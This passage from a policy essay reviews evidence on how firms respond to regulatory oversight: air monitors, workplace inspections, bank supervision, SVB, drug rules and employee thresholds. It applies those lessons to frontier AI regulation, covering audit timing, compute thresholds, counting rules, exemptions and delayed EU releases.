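The EPA's internal watchdog, the OIG, examined more recent data in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), covering 1,187 sites that measured fine particles between 2014 and 2020. Pollution around monitors that ran one day in three was about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. The results for monitors that ran one day in six, the main type in Zou's study, were inconclusive.

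Unlike Zou, EPA OIG also found a gap of about 4% at daily sites. A daily monitor is scheduled to run every day, so it goes offline only when it breaks down or somebody stops it. EPA OIG suggests that some agencies may schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The gap may also have a more innocent explanation. The data combine satellite readings with readings from the ground monitors themselves, so an estimate made without the local monitor could differ for technical reasons.

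When the watchdog's staff screened 877 sites individually, they found worse air on offline days at 36% of the intermittent sites and 4% of the daily ones. They flagged 173 sites, 31 of which would have gone from meeting the federal standard to failing it if the readings had included the gap. The staff found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site. Industry representatives told the EPA that planning production around the monitors would not be economical for a plant.

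Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether pollution monitors produce fewer readings on days when local governments have issued pollution alerts, which show that officials expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City normally produced readings on 88% of its scheduled days, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days. Among 1,359 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors were more likely to show this pattern in counties that had already failed the federal standard. EPA officials offered a benign explanation, that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss a quarter of its scheduled readings, so an agency can miss readings on alert days without breaking the rules.

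The EPA has little capacity to look for such patterns by hand. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points in detail. The air agency would have submitted an estimated 446,000 on fine particles alone. The watchdog recommended that the EPA stop circulating the calendar widely and regularly screen monitors against independent measurements. The EPA accepted both recommendations and had completed the first by the time the evaluation came out. The problem had also been shrinking because agencies had moved to daily monitoring. Intermittent sites fell from 58% of the total in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

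### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors can order repairs and impose fines, so their visits may have longer-lasting effects than air monitors, which only measure pollution. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that it had not. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or were more likely to close.

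The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly have been anywhere between 2% and 18%. The comparison was also less random than the study's title implies. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that the researchers lacked the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and other characteristics. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. The department rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

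A federal programme later allowed a stronger test, because the researchers knew which workplaces had entered the lottery for inspections but were not chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each injury prevented. The reduction in injuries narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the researchers again found no effect on sales, employment or survival.

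The same researchers' final analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated a larger reduction in serious injuries, of 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The earlier estimate may be lower partly because it doesn't adjust for inspections in the comparison group. Within three years of the lottery, inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost it. The researchers also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits would reduce injuries most.

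All these figures measure the effect of being inspected. They leave out the effect of knowing that an inspection might come, which would also influence uninspected workplaces. The total benefit of having inspectors could therefore be greater than the measured effect.

### Two supervisors for one bank

Scrutiny also depends on who examines the firm. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rotation doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither supervisor should systematically find the bank in worse health than the other does.

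*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) nevertheless found that federal supervisors were systematically tougher. In examinations from 1996 to 2010, they downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the downgrades by giving more upgrades. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as limited "window-dressing".

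In states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and the failures were more costly. This correlation is weaker evidence than the rota provides, because such states may differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues found two main reasons for leniency: state supervisors worried about the local economy, especially when unemployment was high, and they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

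The state supervisors' professional association objected strongly to an earlier draft, arguing that state and federal examiners share information and often work together, so a rating can't be credited to one of them (CSBS, 2012). It also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating is more accurate. The first objection doesn't easily explain the results, since close cooperation should make the two sets of ratings more alike. The second is harder to answer from ratings alone, and it matters whether the tougher supervisors were preventing losses or just being severe.

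Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, looked at what happened to the banks themselves. They used the same rota to compare banks that were due for a federal examination early in the 2008 financial crisis with banks that were due for a state one. At the end of 2007 the two groups had been very similar. The table shows the estimated effects of stricter supervision:

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average for the banks studied |
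|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time until failure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, for banks that failed | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% of the bank's assets |
| Growth in lending, 2008–2013 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |
| Growth in number of branches | 3.1 percentage points lower | 6% |
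| Growth in number of employees | 2.1 percentage points lower | 5% |

Strict supervisors made banks admit losses and closed the weakest sooner, before their losses grew, but they also reduced lending during a recession. Some of the loans that banks didn't make would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, but Correia and colleagues think sound businesses also found it harder to borrow. They don't claim to know whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The estimates for failed banks are less certain than the others because they come from only 116 banks.

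Stricter supervision can increase lending. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied banks that moved to stricter supervisors after the government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. These banks increased small-business lending by roughly 10% on average, with the largest increases among banks that had plenty of capital or changed their management practices. Strict supervisors may help healthy banks by making them correct poor practices, but a weak bank in a crisis has to shrink.

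### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for all but the largest US banks, and the Federal Reserve carried out the changes in 2019. One beneficiary was Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mainly technology companies backed by venture capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

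The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did not do enough to get them fixed once they saw them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Its supervisors evidently knew a good deal about the bank but lacked the readiness to act that scrutiny also requires.

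KQED reported that Barr's review attributed part of this failure to the 2019 changes and to a shift towards less assertive supervision. The changes also let the bank hold less capital and fewer assets that it could quickly turn into cash. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that higher requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. According to the review's preface, the staff wrote it in a hurry and with the benefit of hindsight.

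Critics thought the review gave too little weight to other causes. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* pointed to inflation and to the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises, which reduced the value of the bank's securities. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who later took over Barr's role, called for an independent review and eventually commissioned one from a consulting firm, Starling.

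Bowman announced Starling's initial findings in September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse. Starling blamed the delay on a long-standing culture in which staff were afraid to act unless they were certain they were right, and in which nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. It concluded that neither the 2018 framework nor instructions from the former vice chair had caused the delay.

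Neither review came from a wholly disinterested party. Barr had replaced Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes, and Bowman had voted for those changes. In a 3 June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence because the firm appeared to have close ties to Quarles.

The two reviews conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Both found that supervisors saw trouble and were slow to respond, but they disagree about why. Even if Starling is right about the delay, the lower capital and liquidity requirements may still have weakened the bank. One bank's collapse can't show whether they did, because nobody can observe the same bank under the old rules.

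### What heavy regulation costs

A regulator that is too strict also does harm, but a power station that nobody built or a death that an earlier medicine would have prevented is harder to see than a bank failure or a factory accident. Some of the costs can still be measured. Zou cites research by Greenstone, List and Syverson, who found that manufacturers in US counties that failed the air quality standards lost productivity worth about $20 billion a year in revenue.

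Nuclear power is probably the best-known industry whose high prices critics blame on safety rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that US regulators kept adding requirements, even to plants already under construction, and that this quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant. Builders had to tear out and redo finished work while interest accumulated on their loans.

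Later research attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, broke down the costs of US plants over five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulation explained only part of the rise. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

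This doesn't fully answer Cohen, because regulation can itself create soft costs. If a crew waits for an inspector's approval, the delay appears in the accounts as low productivity. International comparisons don't settle the question either. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea while they rose steeply in the United States, so rising costs are not inevitable. But South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly, which would have saved money under almost any regulator. The fair conclusion is that changing the rules during construction was expensive, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of poor management and one-off designs. A full account would also include the accidents the rules prevented and the deaths from air pollution where utilities burned coal instead.

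In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half. He saw little evidence that the missing drugs had been the ineffective ones, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. His before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the law's effect, because other countries saw a decline in the same period without the same law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but considerably further in the United States. This suggests that the effect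 of regulation was smaller than Peltzman estimated but still substantial.

A 1992 reform provided evidence from the opposite direction. Drug companies began paying fees that allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if faster review caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons, the loss would have been about 56,000 years. On these figures, the earlier delays had caused the loss of more years of life than they saved.

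Most of the gain came from having more reviewers, and the deadlines may have done harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to later have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, an agency that wants to review quickly and carefully needs more staff as well as a deadline.

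Reporting rules can also produce paperwork without much change in practice. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a short checklist for operating theatres at hospitals in eight cities, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists, and the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared 101 of those hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. Deaths had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the original hospitals had trained their teams to use the list properly, while a hospital can satisfy a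 reporting rule by ticking the boxes. The Ontario study covered only the three months before and after the change and can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Dietary supplements

Makers of dietary supplements in the United States face much lighter rules than drug companies. Under a 1994 law, they can generally sell a product without first proving to the FDA that it is safe or works. The agency must show that a supplement is unsafe before taking it off the market. Until the end of 2007, companies did not have to tell the agency about serious harm to their customers.

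Ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, shows how much a regulator can miss under such rules. In *Dietary Supplements*, the US General Accounting Office (2003) examined records of customer calls to Metabolife, a leading seller, and found 14,684 complaints of health problems, many of them minor. The company had received them over several years and had no legal duty to report them to the FDA. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, a decade after the law took effect.

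Undeclared drugs are a continuing problem in dietary supplements. In *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Warnings*, Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found unapproved drug ingredients between 2007 and 2016. Most were for sexual enhancement or weight loss. Hiding a drug in a supplement is illegal, so this is outright evasion. The count covers only what the FDA caught, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, and there is no similar group of closely supervised supplement makers to compare. Light regulation also has benefits, since vitamins are cheap and easy to buy, and most buyers come to no harm.

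### From factories and banks to AI developers

The air pollution studies are most relevant to the timing of oversight. A developer subject to Illinois's audits will know to expect one every year, and California lets a company propose its own schedule for reporting on the risks of internal use. If a developer took more care only in the weeks before a review, the review would make it look more careful than it was during the rest of the year. No study has shown that AI developers do this. An auditor could reduce the incentive by choosing past dates at random and asking for the records from those days, if the developer has to keep them.

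Independent measurement will be harder to arrange for frontier models than for air pollution. Zou found the gap using satellites, which can observe the air above a factory without the owner's permission. Much of what matters about a frontier model happens inside the developer's computer systems, and an outsider can see it only if the developer or an employee provides access.

There are also too few developers for the kind of experiment that worked in factories. Suppose five companies each have 20 reportable incidents per year, or 100 in total. Inspections that reduced incidents by 9%, as in the workplace studies, would prevent nine, but chance alone would typically move the total by about ten in either direction. A regulator could learn more by randomly varying which models or periods it examines closely. The small number of companies is also an advantage, because an agency that oversees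 only five doesn't need a lottery to decide which to visit and could watch all of them continuously if it had enough qualified staff.

Speed is a larger difference. Workplace injuries fell gradually over several years, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had about a year to act on what they knew. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times between two annual audits, so an auditor's findings can be out of date before anyone acts on them. Changing the rules frequently would be an expensive solution, if the experience of nuclear builders is any guide. A duty that stays the same while models change, such as keeping records or reporting incidents, is less likely to force a developer to redo finished work.

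The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on how to measure harm from AI. Safety inspectors can count injuries, and air agencies can weigh the particles on a filter. The catastrophes that the state AI laws aim to prevent have no comparable record, and counting lesser incidents could mislead. Banks reported more bad loans under tougher supervisors, partly because those supervisors made them admit to losses they already had. Similarly, if reported AI incidents rise after New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect in January 2027, the models may have become more dangerous, or companies may have started to report incidents they used to keep private.

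## Thresholds, exemptions and borders: which firms a rule covers

Inspections and reporting duties affect only the companies that a law covers. Lawmakers would like to cover companies whose AI models could do serious harm, but nobody can measure this potential directly, so they use proxies that are easier to measure, such as training compute or revenue. A proxy requires a threshold, and a firm near it can gain by staying on the side with lighter rules without making its products any safer.

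### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law is a well-measured example. When a firm reaches 50 employees, it takes on many duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Suppose these duties cost €40,000 a year and each additional worker adds €5,000 to annual profit before that cost. A firm with 49 employees and work for 55 would gain €30,000 by growing but spend €40,000 on the duties, so it stays at 49. Growth is profitable only if the firm has work for at least 58 people. Many firms should therefore have 49 employees, and few should have between 50 and 57.

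In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen looked for this pattern in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Normally, each doubling in firm size reduces the number of firms by about the same proportion. France had more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer large firms than predicted. Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to these departures and estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

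The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. These figures leave out whatever workers gain from the rules. Some firms may also have evaded the rules by growing and reporting a false headcount.

Banks have a similar incentive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. A bank that passes $10 billion faces a cap on the fees it earns from debit card payments, among other requirements. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018) that banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly after the act passed. The 2018 law that loosened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank raised the upper threshold to $250 billion.

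These firms gave up growth to stay small, but an AI developer could stay below a compute threshold by giving up much less. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could get below California's threshold by cutting the run by 5%, which would hardly change the model. The incentive is weaker for a company that has already trained a frontier model, because California continues to treat it as a frontier developer. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where the threshold applies to each model separately.

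### Why lawmakers chose training compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) draws on work by Heim and Koessler to list the advantages of using compute as a proxy. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can count it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold leaves out small companies.

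The particular numbers have less justification. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used that threshold. The bill's supporters intended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

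Better algorithms make computation a less reliable proxy for capability, because developers can reach the same performance with less of it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to develop, and that this amount falls by two thirds every year. After one year it would be down to California's threshold, and after four it would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The capability would still be just as dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

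Developers have also found ways to improve models after the main training run. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the usual assumption was that about 99% of training computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1. It had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, to train the model to reason before replying. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that such training after pretraining took 10–20% of training computation.

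A reasoning model also does better on many tasks if it spends longer reasoning. This takes more computation at inference, when someone uses the model, but adds nothing to the computation used in training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. But if inference counted towards the total, a harmless model with enough users would eventually cross any threshold, because every use adds computation.

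The computation used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold each year over the past decade, according to figures cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more large models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss small but capable ones.

### What counts as training

A threshold also needs rules for counting computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that generates artificial training data, and whether work counts twice if a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. It is also unclear how to treat a model below the threshold if its developer used a model above the threshold to help create its more efficient design. States with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, so one state might cover a model that another leaves out.

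Whether the law applies can depend on the answers. The table shows a hypothetical project, with computation in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the California threshold is 10. In this project, the final model learns from examples that a "teacher" model produces, a technique called distillation.

| Activity | Computation used | Narrow count | Full count under Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
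| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training the teacher model | 4.0 | – | 4.0 |
| Generating artificial data | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Failed and discarded runs | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.3 | – | – |
| Total | 14.0 | 7.2 | 13.7 |

The same project falls below the threshold under the narrow count and above it under the full count.

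Casper and colleagues give a real example of a narrow count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model that helped improve V3. DeepSeek was not avoiding a threshold, and its technical report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. But if a law accepted such figures, developers would have a reason to move work into the excluded categories.

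Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to close these gaps. The first is to count all the computation and technical costs of a project, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole.

Developers would not have to count the computation used to create open models and datasets that others have published, since it is often impossible to trace and anyone can use those resources. But a developer might still have to count it for a resource it had released recently, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the computation already used. Developers could also leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, such as testing for national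 security dangers, so that a company near the threshold could not lower its total by testing less.

The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and the fifth requires an itemised report that an auditor can check. The sixth is to have separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either would trigger the rules. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by changing how it gets training data, since paying people to write the data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating it by machine is cheap but uses a lot. The last principle is to update the thresholds and counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

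The exclusion for safety work would probably cause the most disputes. Training a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it better at following ordinary instructions, and a developer near the threshold would want to classify that training as pure risk reduction. Casper and colleagues would make the developer justify the exclusion in its report, but someone would still have to judge the justification. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that investigating how laboratories count their training would take up regulators' time without making anyone safer. Strict accounting stops a developer from understating how much computation it used, but a dangerous model that took little computation to train would still fall below the threshold.

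### How many models each threshold will cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above several thresholds. They assumed that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold each year and that 40% of it would go into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided this computation among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

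| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals, while the last counts only new models, so they aren't directly comparable. Based on the medians, roughly 17 new models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. That number still doubles in two years, but the difference between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier is smaller than it appears from the totals.

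These forecasts, from April 2025, may be too high for 10^26 FLOP, since lawyers writing about the Illinois act in 2026 counted only a handful of models above that level. The forecasts also include some models that will never reach the European market and so won't fall under the EU's rules. But they leave out companies that modify someone else's model, which may have duties too.

If the EU's enforcement unit still had 36 staff at the end of 2028, it would have between four and five models per person under the median forecast. Kumar and Manning suggest more staff, a narrower scope or lighter duties for less risky models. A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the workload steadier. Firms would also find it harder to stay just below the threshold, because a rival's next run could move it. But it could also remove a dangerous model from oversight just because another company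 had trained a bigger one.

The law could instead define frontier models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Such a definition would cover an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses. But someone would have to test models to find out whether the law applied, and developers would have more reason to test less carefully.

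### Exemptions for research and open models

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) divides lawful avoidance of the EU AI Act into staying outside its scope, using an exemption, and fitting into a less strictly regulated category. Exemptions usually exist for good reasons. For example, the act does not apply to models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, because burdensome requirements could prevent useful experiments that pose little risk to the public.

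It is hard to decide what counts as research. Yew and colleagues compare the exemption with one in the international rules on whaling, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year for what it called research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme at the time did not qualify. A frontier developer that wanted to sell access to its model could not rely on the AI Act's research exemption for long, because research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

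The EU also regulates open models more lightly. A company that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from two of the usual duties: preparing technical documentation and informing businesses that build on the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, as Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

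This makes the compute threshold matter more to developers of open models. When an open model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its developer normally takes on both the ordinary duties from which it was exempt and the extra duties for systemic risk. A closed developer already has the ordinary duties, so it takes on only the extra ones. Either developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computation used. The French evidence suggests that a larger jump in duties gives a firm more reason to stay below the threshold.

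### Delaying or withholding a release

A company can also keep a product out of a strict jurisdiction. Suppose that complying with a rule costs k, and that even after an honest attempt to comply there is a probability u that a regulator will find a breach and impose a fine F. If selling the product there would earn M before these costs, the company releases it only if

M > k + uF.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. For the developer with a $20 billion turnover in the earlier examples, the maximum is $800 million, however little it sells in Europe. Suppose a product would earn it $300 million there and compliance would cost $200 million. If the developer saw a 20% chance of the maximum fine, its expected costs would be $360 million and it would not release the product. Clearer guidance that reduced the chance to 10% would lower the expected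 costs to $280 million, and it would go ahead. In this example, uncertainty about the law keeps the product out of Europe even though the company is willing to comply.

The fullest evidence on such decisions comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

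Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law appeared to be the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. In nine cases the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity or limited language support.

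GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. That doesn't rule out a later effect, because the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, before the Commission could enforce them. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that clearer data protection guidance may be one reason. It also says that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

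Even the earlier delays were often limited. European users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at its release, but software developers in the EU could use the model from the start. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should consider the risk of such delays when designing rules (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

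Consumer AI products have continued to reach the EU late. In June 2026 Apple said it could not yet launch its redesigned assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones there. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026), the obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Apple said the Commission had accepted none of its suggestions for complying. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that by October, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots had also launched in the United States but largely not in the EU.

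### Documented cases and conjecture

Companies have openly withheld AI products because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal version of its Llama model, one that handles more than text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans to release advanced AI* reported that the decision concerned the GDPR. Regulators had ordered Meta to stop training its models on EU users' Facebook and Instagram posts.

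A licence can have a similar effect. Tencent (2025), a Chinese technology company, published its Hunyuan3D 2.0 model under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The model generates 3D objects and is not a frontier language model. The exclusion alone does not establish Tencent's motive.

It is also unclear whether some companies hold products back to put pressure on lawmakers. Experts raised this possibility with Euronews (2024) after OpenAI launched a voice feature in the UK but not in the EU. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers believe companies are slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Both could be true, and the timing of a launch can't establish a company's motive. European law also requires companies to keep a product out of Europe if it breaks that law.

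There is much less evidence about thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, and Casper and colleagues warn of "creative compliance", but neither names a developer that has limited a model's size to avoid a rule. Yew and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that there was still little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act. For now, the claim that developers shrink models to avoid regulation is conjecture based on their incentives and on what firms in other industries have done.

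Such behaviour would be hard to detect. Garicano and colleagues could see a cluster at 49 employees because they had records of the sizes of a great many firms. But only a few models are near 10^26 FLOP, and developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Three models just below the threshold could be a coincidence, and outside estimates may be too rough to show which side of it a model is on. Itemised accounts would help a regulator only if developers also had to file them for models somewhat below the threshold.

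### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a company as a whole because of its size or activity. In their example, the rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on computation, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

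They compare AI developers with banks. US law regulates many financial companies based on characteristics such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation focuses on each product, since a medicine does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer changes its models constantly, and some of its risks come from elsewhere in the company, such as poor protection of valuable algorithms or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

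Covering the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. A developer that combines two old models, or gives an existing one better tools, might argue that it has released nothing new. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could instead require it to report regularly on any major new capabilities it finds, and separately on decisions likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially.

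A spending threshold can be harder to avoid than a training compute threshold. A developer that spends $5 billion a year would have to cut its research by 80% to get below $1 billion, and would probably lose its place at the frontier. Cutting one training run by 5% to stay under a compute threshold would be far easier. Companies close to the spending threshold still have an incentive to avoid it, since one that planned to spend $1.02 billion could get under it by postponing a few purchases until January.

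The state laws are already partly entity-based, because most of their duties depend on a developer's revenue. But a new start-up that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing would fall below the revenue threshold, whatever model it was training. A spending trigger would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. A company that expected to spend $900 million would still not be covered, which would protect new competitors from heavy compliance costs but leave their early work less supervised.

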